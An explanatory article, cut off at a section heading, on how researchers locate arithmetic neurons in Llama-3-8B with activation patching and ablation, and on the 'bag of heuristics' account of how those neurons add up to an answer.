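# Arithmetic neurons in Llama-3: how they are found, and whether editing or replacing them makes the model calculate more reliably

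## Llama-3's feedforward layers and the arithmetic they are tested on

Llama-3 is a family of large language models that Meta released in 2024. A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, so it can answer an arithmetic problem by predicting, for example, that "158" follows "226 - 68 =". Llama-3 usually gets such problems right in one pass, without writing out any steps. It learned to do this in training, which adjusted billions of numbers in the network, called weights, to improve its text predictions. No programmer gave it a subtraction routine, so anyone who wants to know what routine it uses, if any, has to work it out from the weights.

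Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model computes its answers internally. Short sums suit this work because their answers are undisputed and a script can generate thousands of them. In Llama-3, the search for the parts that do arithmetic has narrowed to a small share of the neurons in the feedforward layers. Researchers have mostly studied two versions with 8 billion weights, Llama-3-8B (April 2024) and Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024). The two have the same dimensions but different weights, so a finding about one needs checking in the other.

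### One pass over "226 - 68 ="

Llama-3 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Its tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000. It splits "226 - 68 =", the running example in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), into four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8B versions.

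From then on every position keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each of the 32 layers adds to it twice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the update for one layer like this, leaving out a rescaling step:

```
x_mid  = x + Attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)
```

A feedforward layer is also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector is the starting vector plus all the layers' contributions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to split a prediction into one contribution per component, and most research on arithmetic neurons depends on that split.

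Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each layer has 32 attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the current vector. Few heads matter for arithmetic, and Nikankin and colleagues found three in Llama-3-8B that serve all four operations. One in layer 2 copies the operator to the equals sign, which is the last position. One in layer 15 copies the second number there, and one in layer 16 copies the first.

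Most papers number the layers 0 to 31, so layers 15 and 16 sit in the middle of the network. Two other experiments on Llama-3-8B point to the same place. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, blocked attention between positions layer by layer on sums of three numbers, and performance held up as long as the last position could still draw on the others in layers 15 and 16. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, worked on three-digit addition and switched off all attention from a chosen layer to the end. With layer 16 included in the cut, accuracy fell to about zero. With the cut one layer later, at least 99.9% of the answers survived. (Yan counts layers from 1, so the paper calls this layer 17.)

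The results are less clear-cut for other operations. Mamidanna and colleagues tested their stripped-down version of the model, which can move information only during a brief window, on two-number problems that the full model gets right. It solved 99% of the subtractions, 85% of the additions and 71% of the multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues needed 20 attention heads to account for multiplication, some as late as layer 22, compared with six for each of the other operations.

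Feedforward layers process each position separately, without access to the other positions. At the positions of the two numbers, the first feedforward layer adds numerical detail to each number's vector, for instance whether it exceeds 100. Once attention has brought both numbers to the equals sign, the feedforward layers at that position do the rest of the calculation, so nearly all the research is on neurons there.

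After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the equals sign by one more table of weights. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The answer is the token with the highest score, so to answer "158", the model must give that token a higher logit than "157", "168" and every other token.

### The gated neuron

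The feedforward layer in Llama-3 computes

```
MLP(h) = (SiLU(W_gate h) * W_up h) W_down
```

Here h is the residual-stream vector at one position, and the star means multiplying entry by entry. W_gate, W_up and W_down are tables of weights, each with 14,336 rows of 4,096 numbers. SiLU is the function SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(-x)), which is close to zero for strongly negative x and close to x for large positive x.

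Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, define a neuron as one row from each table: a gate vector g, an up vector u and a down vector d. Written neuron by neuron, the same formula reads

```
a_i    = SiLU(g_i · h) × (u_i · h)
MLP(h) = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + ... + a_14336 d_14336
```

The dot stands for the inner product, which measures how far h points along the other vector. The number a_i is the neuron's activation. Suppose the gate product is 3 and the up product is -2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 2.86 × (-2) ≈ -5.7, and the neuron adds about -5.7 times its down vector to the residual stream. If the gate product were -6 instead, the activation would be about 0.03 and the neuron would add almost nothing.

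The layer's output is a sum of 14,336 fixed vectors, each scaled by an activation that depends on the prompt. Some of these down vectors directly raise the logits of particular number tokens. For example, neuron 12,439 in layer 24 has a high activation on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of tokens in that range, including 158. Because the output is a sum, a researcher can remove one neuron's contribution by setting its activation a_i to zero. This leaves the rest of that layer's output unchanged, though it affects later layers.

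The gate makes Llama's neurons harder to interpret than those of older models. Each activation is the product of two values computed from h, so a neuron can compute one from each operand and combine them. In GPT-J and Pythia, two earlier open models common in this literature, a neuron has only one input vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, chose GPT-J for their main analysis for that reason, although Llama-3.1-8B adds far more accurately. Some of the best-known evidence about "Llama-style" arithmetic therefore comes from GPT-J, which has simpler neurons.

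The sizes here come from Meta's description of the models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The 8B model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 weights, so the feedforward layers hold about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion weights. Searching these layers for arithmetic neurons therefore means searching most of the model.

### Why whole numbers up to 999

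Researchers chose the Llama-3 family partly because Meta published the weights. Experiments on neurons require access to the activations inside the model, which companies that sell only a model's outputs do not provide.

The other reason is the tokenizer. Newer Llama versions have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits, while early Llama models and the Qwen family split numbers into single digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, picked three Llama-3 models for exactly this property. If both operands and the result lie between 0 and 999, the whole answer is one prediction at one position, and an experimenter can read the effect of any change off a single set of logits. GPT-J's single tokens stop at 361 and Pythia's at 557.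 (Nikankin and colleagues and Yan put Llama-3's limit at 1,000. That is hard to square with a tokenizer that cuts longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, as *IGC* (2025), a paper on attaching a calculator to Llama-3.1-8B, describes. It would split 1000 into 100 and 0.)

Llama-3 writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it needs all three digits ready at once, whereas a model that writes digit by digit can work out the hundreds first and the units later. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that, at the moment of answering, all three digits are recoverable from Llama-3's internal vectors, while only the leading digit is recoverable with high accuracy from those of Gemma and Mistral, which write single digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not carry over to models that work digit by digit. Three-digit tokens may also reduce performance,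 since controlled experiments reviewed in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* found better arithmetic with single-digit tokens.

### How often the model is right

The 8B models are good at these arithmetic problems but still some way from reliable. In every row below, the result is a whole number that fits in one token, and division is either exact or rounded down.

| Model | Numbers | + | − | × | ÷ | Source |
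|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | operands 0–300 | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% | Nikankin and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | operands 0–100 | 96% | 90% | 94% | 97% | Mamidanna and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | sums 200–999 | 99% | | | | Yan |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,520 products up to 999 | | | 75% | | Naganna and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | operands 0–100 | 95% | 52% | 74% | 81% | Mamidanna and colleagues |
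| Llama-3.1-8B | operands 0–99 | 98% | | | | Kantamneni and Tegmark |

The division accuracy overstates the model's ability, because with operands up to 300 and rounding down, half of the division prompts have the answer 0. Llama-3.1-8B got 52% of two-number subtraction problems right but 96% of problems of the form A - B - C. The three-number template put spaces around the signs, while the two-number template did not. This suggests that the wording of the prompt explains the lower score at least as much as any inability to subtract.

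Naganna and colleagues tested how wording affects accuracy. Llama-3-8B solved 75.4% of their multiplications when they were written as plain symbols, 96.9% when the same products were written as Python code, and 65.3% when they were written as word problems. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to a specific model and prompt format. Most studies of the neurons, including those of Nikankin and colleagues and of Naganna and colleagues, identify them using only prompts that the model answers correctly, so they describe how the model gets answers right, and its errors need separate study.

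By late 2026 Llama-3-8B is an old, small model, far behind the strongest current systems. In 2024 Meta judged its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, comparable to GPT-4. That model scored 73.8% on the competition problems in MATH, against 51.9% for the 8B version, both with written-out reasoning. Meta has since moved to Llama 4, which uses a different design. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists two models, with 109 billion and 400 billion weights, that each activate only 17 billion at a time. Even the Llama 3.1 models that Meta trained to follow instructions can use outside tools, so in ordinary use a model need not do arithmetic unaided. Research on Llama-3-8B is evidence about how one well-studied transformer does mental arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found much the same structure in the 70-billion-weight version, which belongs to the same family.

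### Four ways to intervene, and two disagreements

Four techniques recur in the experiments. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts, and the drop in accuracy measures how much the component mattered. Activation patching runs the model on one prompt, say "226 - 68 =", and replaces an activation with the value it had on another, say "21 + 17 =", to see whether the answer changes. Probing trains a simple classifier to predict a quantity, such as the correct result, from the residual stream at a given layer and position. Steering pushes activations toward chosen values during a run without changing the weights.

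A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) contrasts this limit with the causal evidence from patching. The review also lists as an open problem whether steering carries over to new cases.

Researchers who use these tools on the same family of models disagree about whether the neurons follow an organised method. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that they do not, and that the model gets the right answer because enough neurons, each responding to a simple numerical pattern, happen to push the output towards it. Kantamneni and Tegmark, and later Feucht and colleagues, conclude that the model encodes numbers as angles and adds them by an explicit procedure. If the model follows a procedure, researchers could look for a faulty step in it, whereas a loose collection of rules may have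 no single place to fix.

They also disagree about whether anyone can repair the arithmetic without training a new model. Nikankin and colleagues doubt it, and suggest that better arithmetic may require changes to training and architecture rather than steering afterward. But Naganna and colleagues took problems that Llama-3-8B got wrong in one format and right in another, copied the activations of a limited set of neurons from the correct run into the incorrect one, and corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. Their repair requires a run in which the model already had the answer, so fixing a problem that the model gets wrong in every format would require another source for the right activations.

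## How researchers locate the neurons

Researchers look for the neurons that do arithmetic in Llama-3-8B with activation patching. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) brought this method to arithmetic in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, and the main studies of Llama-3 neurons use their scoring formula unchanged.

### Copying an activation from one problem to another

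Stolfo and colleagues worked mainly on GPT-J and patched whole layers, because a separate test for each neuron was impractical in a model with billions of weights. Nikankin and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3-8B, first to whole layers and attention heads and then to single neurons. With their running example, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on a counterfactual prompt, "21 + 17 =", and store all its activations.
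2. Run it on the original prompt, "226 - 68 =", but replace the activation of one component with the stored value.
3. Compare the probabilities of the two answers, 158 and 38, with those from an unpatched run.
4. Repeat for every component, average over many pairs of prompts, and rank the components by the size of the effect.
5. Keep the top-ranked components, replace everything else with average activations, and check whether the model still favours the right answer.

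The choice of counterfactual determines what the test can find. If a component behaves the same way on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, so it scores zero however much the model depends on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden, which reveals the components that handle the difference between them but not those that register that the question is about a political leader. In arithmetic, the method misses a neuron that only signals that a number comes next.

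Stolfo and colleagues used this property to separate the parts of GPT-J that carry the operands from the parts that carry the result. They chose pairs with different operands and the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, which both equal 32. A layer that holds the operands should still have a large effect on such a pair, while a layer that holds the result should have almost none. They then calculated the share of the feedforward layers' total effect that came from the later half of the layers at the last position, measuring each effect as log(effect + 1).

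| Pairs of prompts | Goat (LLaMA trained further on arithmetic) | LLaMA 7B | GPT-J | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results differ | 33.5% | 36.1% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Result the same | 7.4% | 7.5% | 4.4% | 5.8% |

The sharp drop in the bottom row is good evidence that these layers add information about the result. In GPT-J the effect peaked at layers 19 and 20. The attention layers, by contrast, had much the same effect in both conditions, which fits the idea that they only deliver the operands. The first LLaMA writes numbers digit by digit, so its experiment covered only single-digit results.

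### The effect score and its weak point

To measure the effect of a patch, Nikankin and colleagues use the formula from Stolfo and colleagues with the labels of the two prompts swapped:

```
rise     = (P*(r') - P(r')) / P(r')
fall     = (P(r) - P*(r)) / P*(r)
E(r, r') = (rise + fall) / 2
```

Here r is the correct answer to the original prompt and r' the correct answer to the counterfactual one. P is the probability before the patch and P* the probability after it. Suppose the patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The rise divided by the probability before the patch is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, the fall divided by the probability after the patch is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, and E is their average, 1.5. Equivalently, E is the average of the factors by which the two probabilities changed, 3 and 2, minus 1.

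In this example, a rise of two percentage points in the probability of the wrong answer adds twice as much to E as a fall of forty points in that of the right one. The imbalance becomes extreme at smaller probabilities. If a patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.000001 to 0.0001 and lowers that of 158 from 0.90 to 0.89, the model still answers 158, but E is about 49.5. A neuron that does this on one prompt in a hundred, and has no effect on the rest, has an average E of about 0.5, the same as a neuron that halves the probability of the right answer on every prompt.

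The score also has no upper limit but cannot fall below -1, so neurons that push the model away from the right answer get only small negative scores. Reversing the first example changes its score from 1.5 to -0.58.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found this problem when they repeated the GPT-J experiment. The formula produced an extremely sharp peak at certain layers, which they traced to a term that divides by the model's tiny pre-patch probability for the answer the patch introduces. They recommend using the logit difference instead, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. A component that raises the logits of all number tokens equally doesn't change this difference, and a component that works against the answer shows up clearly.

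The choice of metric probably matters little for the arithmetic results at the level of layers and heads. Nikankin and colleagues recomputed their effects from logits and found the same top components, though on a different scale. Stolfo and colleagues also tried the difference in log probabilities and reached the same conclusions. But the check by Nikankin and colleagues covered layers and attention heads, and a few extreme prompts could more easily change the ranking of thousands of individual neurons, many of which have small effects.

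### From 32 layers to 200 neurons per layer

For each operator, Nikankin and colleagues used 200 prompts that Llama-3-8B had answered correctly, 100 to find the important components and the other 100 to test them. Patching the feedforward layers affected the answer more than patching the attention heads did.

The next step tests whether the chosen set, which interpretability researchers call a circuit, can do the job without the rest. Nikankin and colleagues computed the average activation of every component over all prompts with operands from 0 to 300, across all four operators. They then replaced every component outside the circuit with its average and measured

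```
F(c) = (NL(c) - NL(none)) / (NL(M) - NL(none))
```

The faithfulness score is calculated from three values of NL, which is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. NL(c) is the value when only the circuit c works normally, NL(none) is the value when the researchers have averaged out everything, and NL(M) is the value in the intact model M, which is always 1 because the model got these prompts right. The circuit's average faithfulness score was 0.96: 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction, 0.90 for multiplication and 0.96 for division.

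The model can give the wrong answer even when faithfulness is 0.96. If the right token has a logit of 19.6 and some other token has 20, NL(c) is 0.98, and with NL(none) at 0.5, faithfulness comes out at 0.96. The score therefore doesn't mean that 96% of the answers survive. Adding the same constant to every logit also changes NL, even though it leaves all the probabilities the same. So faithfulness is more useful for comparing circuits in one model than for measuring accuracy.

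To find where the answer first appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe for every layer and position to pick the answer out of 1,000 possibilities. The probes succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. Naganna and colleagues ran a similar probe on the same model, and its accuracy first passed 50% at layer 19 and peaked at 92.4% in layer 29. The amount of training data may explain the difference, because Naganna and colleagues had about 9,400 symbolic prompts covering 990 answers, fewer than ten per answer on average, while Nikankin and colleagues used every correctly answered prompt in their range. Both groups searched for neurons from layer 16 up.

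Nikankin and colleagues then patched every neuron in those layers at the last position and found that few had a large effect. Faithfulness was high when they kept only the 200 highest-ranked neurons in each layer, about 1.4% of the layer, and set the others to their average activations. That makes 3,200 neurons per operator across 16 layers. The test left the feedforward layers below 16 intact, so this count covers only the second half of the network. In a separate test on the first feedforward layer, about 1% of its neurons were enough.

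The four operators have partly different neurons. Nikankin and colleagues say that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique, and they therefore treat the neurons as four separate circuits. They base this figure on intersection over union, the number of neurons two operators share divided by the number that appear in either set, which averaged 54%. For two sets of 3,200 neurons, that means about 2,240 are shared, or 70% of each set. At most about 30% of an operator's neurons can therefore be unique to it, so the circuits overlap more than the 45% figure suggests.

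### Attribution patching as a first filter

Exact patching is expensive because each neuron needs its own run. Sixteen layers of 14,336 neurons make 229,376 runs for one pair of prompts, and about 92 million for 100 pairs and four operators. Naganna and colleagues cut this down with attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every neuron at once:

```
E ≈ (a_counterfactual - a_original) × dE/da
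```

The first factor is the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts. The second is the gradient, the rate at which E changes when the activation moves slightly from its original value. One backward pass, the same calculation used to adjust the weights in training, gives the gradients for all neurons at once. So each pair of prompts needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, whatever the number of neurons.

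The estimate assumes that the effect grows linearly with the neuron's activation. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on the original prompt and 6 on the counterfactual, and the gradient is 0.02, the estimated effect is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. But the real effect could be far larger if some later neuron's gate opens only once the activation passes 4. Naganna and colleagues therefore use attribution patching only to pick 2,000 candidates per layer. They then patch those candidates one by one, which takes about a seventh as many runs as a full search, and keep the top 200.

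The estimate avoids the trouble that tiny denominators cause in the exact score. For very small changes, each term of E becomes a change in log probability, and the terms sum to half the change in the logit difference between r' and r. The first filter therefore ranks neurons by roughly the measure that Zhang and Nanda recommend, and the trouble arises only in the second stage.

Naganna and colleagues also changed the ranking rule in the first stage, ordering neurons by mean effect plus one standard deviation to favour "high and consistent causal effects". But adding the standard deviation favours neurons whose effects vary more from prompt to prompt. This may still be useful, because a neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 will matter in just a few of 100 prompt pairs, and the mean alone would rank it low.

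### Deleting the neurons

A circuit that still works when everything else is averaged out is sufficient, at least by the faithfulness measure. To test directly whether the model also needs those neurons, researchers remove them. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, did this for addition in Llama-3-8B, with operands and results from 0 to 999. They ranked the neurons in layers 16 to 31 with the same effect formula and zeroed the activations of the top 320 overall, about 0.14% of the neurons in those layers. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 0.3%. Zeroing 320 randomly chosen neurons left it at 92.1%, averaged over three random draws.

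This is the clearest result on localisation, and the random control shows that deleting 320 neurons does not always break the model. But that control is fairly easy to pass, because many neurons have activations close to zero on any given prompt, and removing those changes little whatever their function. A harder comparison would delete 320 neurons whose activations on sums are as large as those of the chosen set.

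Setting an activation to zero also does more than delete information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* points out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that zeroing often gives noisy results because it causes disruptions that never occur in normal use. If a neuron's activation on sums ranges from 3 to 5, with an average of 4, most of its output is the same for every sum. Zeroing the activation removes that constant part too. If later layers rely on it, perhaps as a sign that the next token should be a number, the answers will go wrong even though the neuron carries little information about which number is right. Replacing the activation with 4 removes only the variation between sums.

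According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean ablation removes only what varies across a set of prompts. The result therefore depends on which prompts are averaged. Nikankin and colleagues averaged over all four operators, so their baseline keeps what all short arithmetic problems share but removes both the operator and the operands. Averaging over additions alone would keep the operator, and the same circuit could get a different score.

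Two findings suggest that the neurons Du and colleagues found would still look essential under mean ablation. Naganna and colleagues used the same formula to find a set of neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for sums written in symbols, in code and in words. When they mean-ablated these neurons, faithfulness dropped quickly, while removing equally many random neurons had little effect. Du and colleagues also later pushed sums toward particular wrong digits by changing a few dozen neurons, which would be hard to do if the neurons only carried a general signal to produce a number. The size of the collapse, down to 0.3%, is less certain, since some of it may come from the zeroing itself.

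Zhang and Nanda found that the way a prompt is corrupted can change which components appear to matter. They compared adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens with replacing those tokens with similar ones, as the arithmetic studies do. On a task about names in GPT-2 small, the two methods picked out different attention heads. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the numbers concentrated the effect in certain layers up to four times more sharply than noise did, but for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same picture. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur with ordinary text. They did not compare zero and mean ablation, but they extend this concern to ablation. Their advice to use realistic replacement prompts supports the patching step in the Llama-3 studies more than the zeroing that followed it.

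### When other components fill the gap

Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because the rest of the model may compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that ask for facts. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the logit of the model's top answer, and how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. Without compensation it should be at least as large, since replacing the output removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

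This happened because later layers compensated. When McGrath and colleagues knocked out attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more and made up part of the loss. Some late feedforward layers normally suppress the leading answer, and they suppressed it less once the knockout removed the boost to that answer. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

Something similar happens in the Llama models during ordinary use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B and several other models. It measured the cosine similarity between the two contributions, which is 0 for unrelated directions and -1 for opposite ones. In Llama 3.1 8B and the other models with this pattern, the similarity averaged about -0.2 for adjacent layers, so each layer partly undoes what the previous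 one wrote. The correction grows with the size of the previous layer's contribution. It is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, and numbers are among the tokens with the most correction. The measurements used general text, so the strength of the correction at the equals sign of a sum remains an open question. However, the affected layers run up to about layer 20, and they include the layers where the answer to a sum first becomes readable.

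Backup neurons affect the ranking most, because it patches neurons one at a time. If two neurons do the same job and either can cover for the other, patching one barely changes the answer, so both rank low. Deleting neurons in a group, as Du and colleagues did, is less affected because any backup inside the group is deleted too. The sufficiency test shows that 200 neurons per layer can carry out the calculation when the others are held at their averages, but the others may still contribute in a normal run. "About 200 per layer" is therefore best read as the size of one set that works.

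Patching can also mislead in the opposite direction. Changing only one neuron may create a combination of activations that no real prompt would produce. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a paper on an image model, reviews two earlier findings of this kind. Patching part of a layer's activation can change the output by switching on a pathway the model was not using for the task. And the layer where a related patching method locates a fact in a language model does not predict which layer is best to edit. Even if the lists of arithmetic neurons are right, researchers still have to test separately whether editing those neurons improves the model's arithmetic.

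### Which prompts and which other tasks

Nikankin et al. and Naganna et al. searched only on correctly answered prompts, which reduces noise but biases the sample toward problems the model can already solve. Naganna et al. therefore excluded the 621 of their 2,520 multiplication problems that Llama-3-8B got wrong, so the search would not pick out a neuron for regularly causing those errors. Their division sample is also limited because quotients repeat so often that they found only about 96 distinct answers for their symbolic prompts, and they advise caution with those results.

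Stolfo and colleagues tested whether the neurons that matter most for arithmetic also matter for other tasks. They studied layer 19 of GPT-J and used "neuron" to mean one of the 4,096 numbers in the layer's output, whereas the Llama-3 studies mean a hidden unit inside the layer. They ranked these neurons by their effect on each of four tasks and compared the top 400 for each. Sums written in digits and sums written in words shared 50% of their top neurons. Sums shared only 22 to 23% with a task that asks the model to repeat a number from the prompt, which says how many of each of two things Paul has, although the answer to both tasks is a number. The overlap with factual questions was 9 to 10%, about what two random lists would share (9.8%).

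So in GPT-J the neurons that matter for sums are largely different from those that matter for recalling facts, at least in that layer. The comparison considers only which neurons rank in the top 400, not how strong their effects are, and it covers numbers up to 20. For Llama-3, Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that deleting arithmetic neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected, but the deletion tests described above measured only arithmetic. When Du and colleagues zeroed up to 50 neurons tied to one digit of the result, accuracy also fell a little on sums without that digit. They suspect this is due to superposition, in which one neuron takes part in several computations. If they are right, deleting a neuron for one purpose will usually impair other computations.

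## The view that arithmetic is many separate rules

A list of important neurons does not explain how Llama-3-8B subtracts 68 from 226 to get 158. Nikankin and colleagues call their explanation a "bag of heuristics". On their account, each neuron follows a simple rule, and the model produces the right token because the active rules together support it more strongly than any other. Some neurons pass information to later ones, but the model does not follow a fixed sequence of steps like the method children learn for subtraction.

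Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model has memorised rules, each of which covers many problems. This falls between two more familiar possibilities: memorising every answer, which for operands from 0 to 300 would mean 90,601 sums for addition alone, and following an algorithm that works for any pair of numbers.

### Matching a neuron to a rule

A neuron's gate and up vectors determine which problems activate it, and its down vector determines which tokens it then favours. Nikankin and colleagues looked at both. For each of the 3,200 top neurons per operator, they followed this procedure:

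1. Run the model on problems with operands from 0 to 300 and record the neuron's activation at the equals sign. This fills a grid with one row for each first operand and one column for each second operand.
2. Multiply the down vector by the model's final table of weights, which gives a logit for every number token. Researchers call this technique the logit lens.
3. Multiply each cell of the grid by the logit of that problem's correct answer. The cell now shows how strongly the neuron pushes the right answer.
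4. Take a candidate rule, count the problems it covers, and call that number k. Then pick the k problems with the highest values in the grid.
5. If the rule covers at least 60% of the problems picked, the neuron gets the rule as a label.

One rule for subtraction is "the result lies between 150 and 180." Of the 45,451 problems whose result is not negative, 4,216 have a result in that range. A neuron is labeled with this rule if at least 2,530 (60%) of the 4,216 problems that activate it most strongly also have a result in that range. For a neuron unrelated to the rule, the expected number is about 390 (9%).

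Nikankin and colleagues wrote the list of five rule types after looking at many activation grids. A neuron can match several rules at once.

| Type of rule | What the neuron responds to | Example from Llama-3-8B | Some of its strongest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | a value inside an interval | layer 31, neuron 9,208: sums from 240 to 270 | 254, 255, 253 |
| Modulo | a fixed remainder after division | layer 30, neuron 9,988: products divisible by 13 | 585, 936, 546 |
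| Digit pattern | certain digits in certain places | layer 31, neuron 2,919: sums with 6 in the tens place | 164, 163, 464 |
| Identical operands | two equal numbers | layer 30, neuron 8,806: a number minus itself | 0, 000, 006 |
| Multiple results | a few unrelated results (division only) | layer 24, neuron 9,306: quotients 1, 2, 7 and 8 | 8, 446, 770 |

Range, modulo and pattern rules can apply to an operand or to the result. Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron a direct heuristic if its activation depends on both operands and its down vector favours the matching results. All the neurons in the table are direct heuristics. If the activation depends on only one operand, the neuron is usually an indirect heuristic. For example, neuron 10,226 in layer 16 responds to additions whose first number is at most 50, but its strongest tokens, which include 922, 169 and 322, follow no obvious pattern.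 Its output can be interpreted only as information for later layers. The procedure therefore skips steps 2 and 3 for indirect heuristics and uses only the activations.

### How small pushes add up to 158

Nikankin and colleagues illustrate their account with three neurons that are active on "226 - 68 =":

- Neuron 4,942 in layer 17 responds when the second number leaves a remainder between 5 and 25 after division by 50. Here 68 leaves 18. This is an indirect heuristic, so it passes on information about 68 and does not favour particular answers.
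- Neuron 12,439 in layer 24 responds to results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of those tokens.
- Neuron 1,582 in layer 30 responds to results that end in 8 and raises the logits of tokens such as 158, 168 and 178.

A direct neuron's contribution to a token's logit is its activation times the logit that its down vector gives that token, apart from a final rescaling. Suppose the range neuron adds 0.6 to every token from 150 to 180 and the last-digit neuron adds 0.6 to every token ending in 8. Then 158, 168 and 178 each gain 1.2, while 157 and 208 gain 0.6 and 300 gains nothing. A neuron for results with 5 in the tens place would then raise 158 above 168 and 178.

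No single push determines the answer, but small pushes add up quickly because the softmax function turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities. If ten neurons each raise the logit of 158 by 0.6 relative to another answer's, the total difference is 6, which makes 158 about 400 times as probable as that answer.

### Removing the rules

The procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the top neurons for each operator. To test whether the labels also predict what a neuron does in the model, Nikankin and colleagues deleted neurons in two ways.

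In one experiment, for each rule, they set the activations of all its neurons to zero. They then tested the model on 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it does not, all of which the model had answered correctly before. The table gives the model's accuracy with the neurons set to zero, averaged over the rules.

| Operator | Problems the rule covers | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
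| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

The deletion is the same in both columns, so general damage from zeroing should affect both. The extra loss on covered problems is 30 points for addition and 24 for subtraction, which is good evidence that the labels mean something. For multiplication it is only 9 points. Nikankin and colleagues put the average drop on covered problems at 29%, from a starting accuracy of 95%. (The four averages in the table imply a slightly smaller drop, about 26 points.)

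When a rule is removed, the model still solves most of the problems that rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons are inactive on part of the problems their rule covers, so removing them has little effect there. Every problem also matches several rules, so the remaining ones still favour the right answer. This fits an account based on many overlapping rules, whereas deleting an essential step of a single algorithm should do far more damage.

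The other experiment tested individual problems. For each problem the model answered correctly, Nikankin and colleagues used the operands and the correct result to list the rules that should apply. They deleted the neurons that best matched those rules, up to a fixed number per layer, and compared this with deleting equally many neurons from rules that did not apply. Deleting the matching neurons reduced accuracy much more in both Llama-3-8B and the 70-billion-weight version. The effect also appeared in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but it was weaker. So a researcher can use just the problem, its answer and the neurons' labels to predict which neurons the model needs.

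However, that prediction uses the correct result, and neurons that favour 158 matter for the answer 158 regardless of how the model calculated it. A neuron for "the result ends in 8" needs an input that depends on the last digits of both 226 and 68, and its label does not explain how the model combines them. The deletions support the claim that many small effects select the answer, but they do not rule out an organised calculation that produces the neurons' inputs.

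### Rules during training

A model might first learn some other method and later replace it with rules. Nikankin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-6.9B because its developers published copies saved during training. They compared the final copy, from step 143,000, with copies taken every 10,000 steps back to step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance.

The final set of rule-following neurons formed gradually, and some were already present in the earliest copy. On average, the neurons at each stage that were also in the final set accounted for 79% of the rule-following neurons' total contribution. In every copy, removing 25 neurons per layer that matched each problem brought accuracy close to zero, much lower than removing random important neurons did. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of an earlier method that the rules had displaced.

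Even at the end of training, however, Pythia-6.9B solves only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions with operands up to 300, while Llama-3-8B gets nearly all of them right. The experiment shows how rules develop in a model that never becomes reliable at arithmetic. Llama-3-8B may have gone through a later stage that Pythia-6.9B did not reach.

### Why some answers are wrong, and the case against repair

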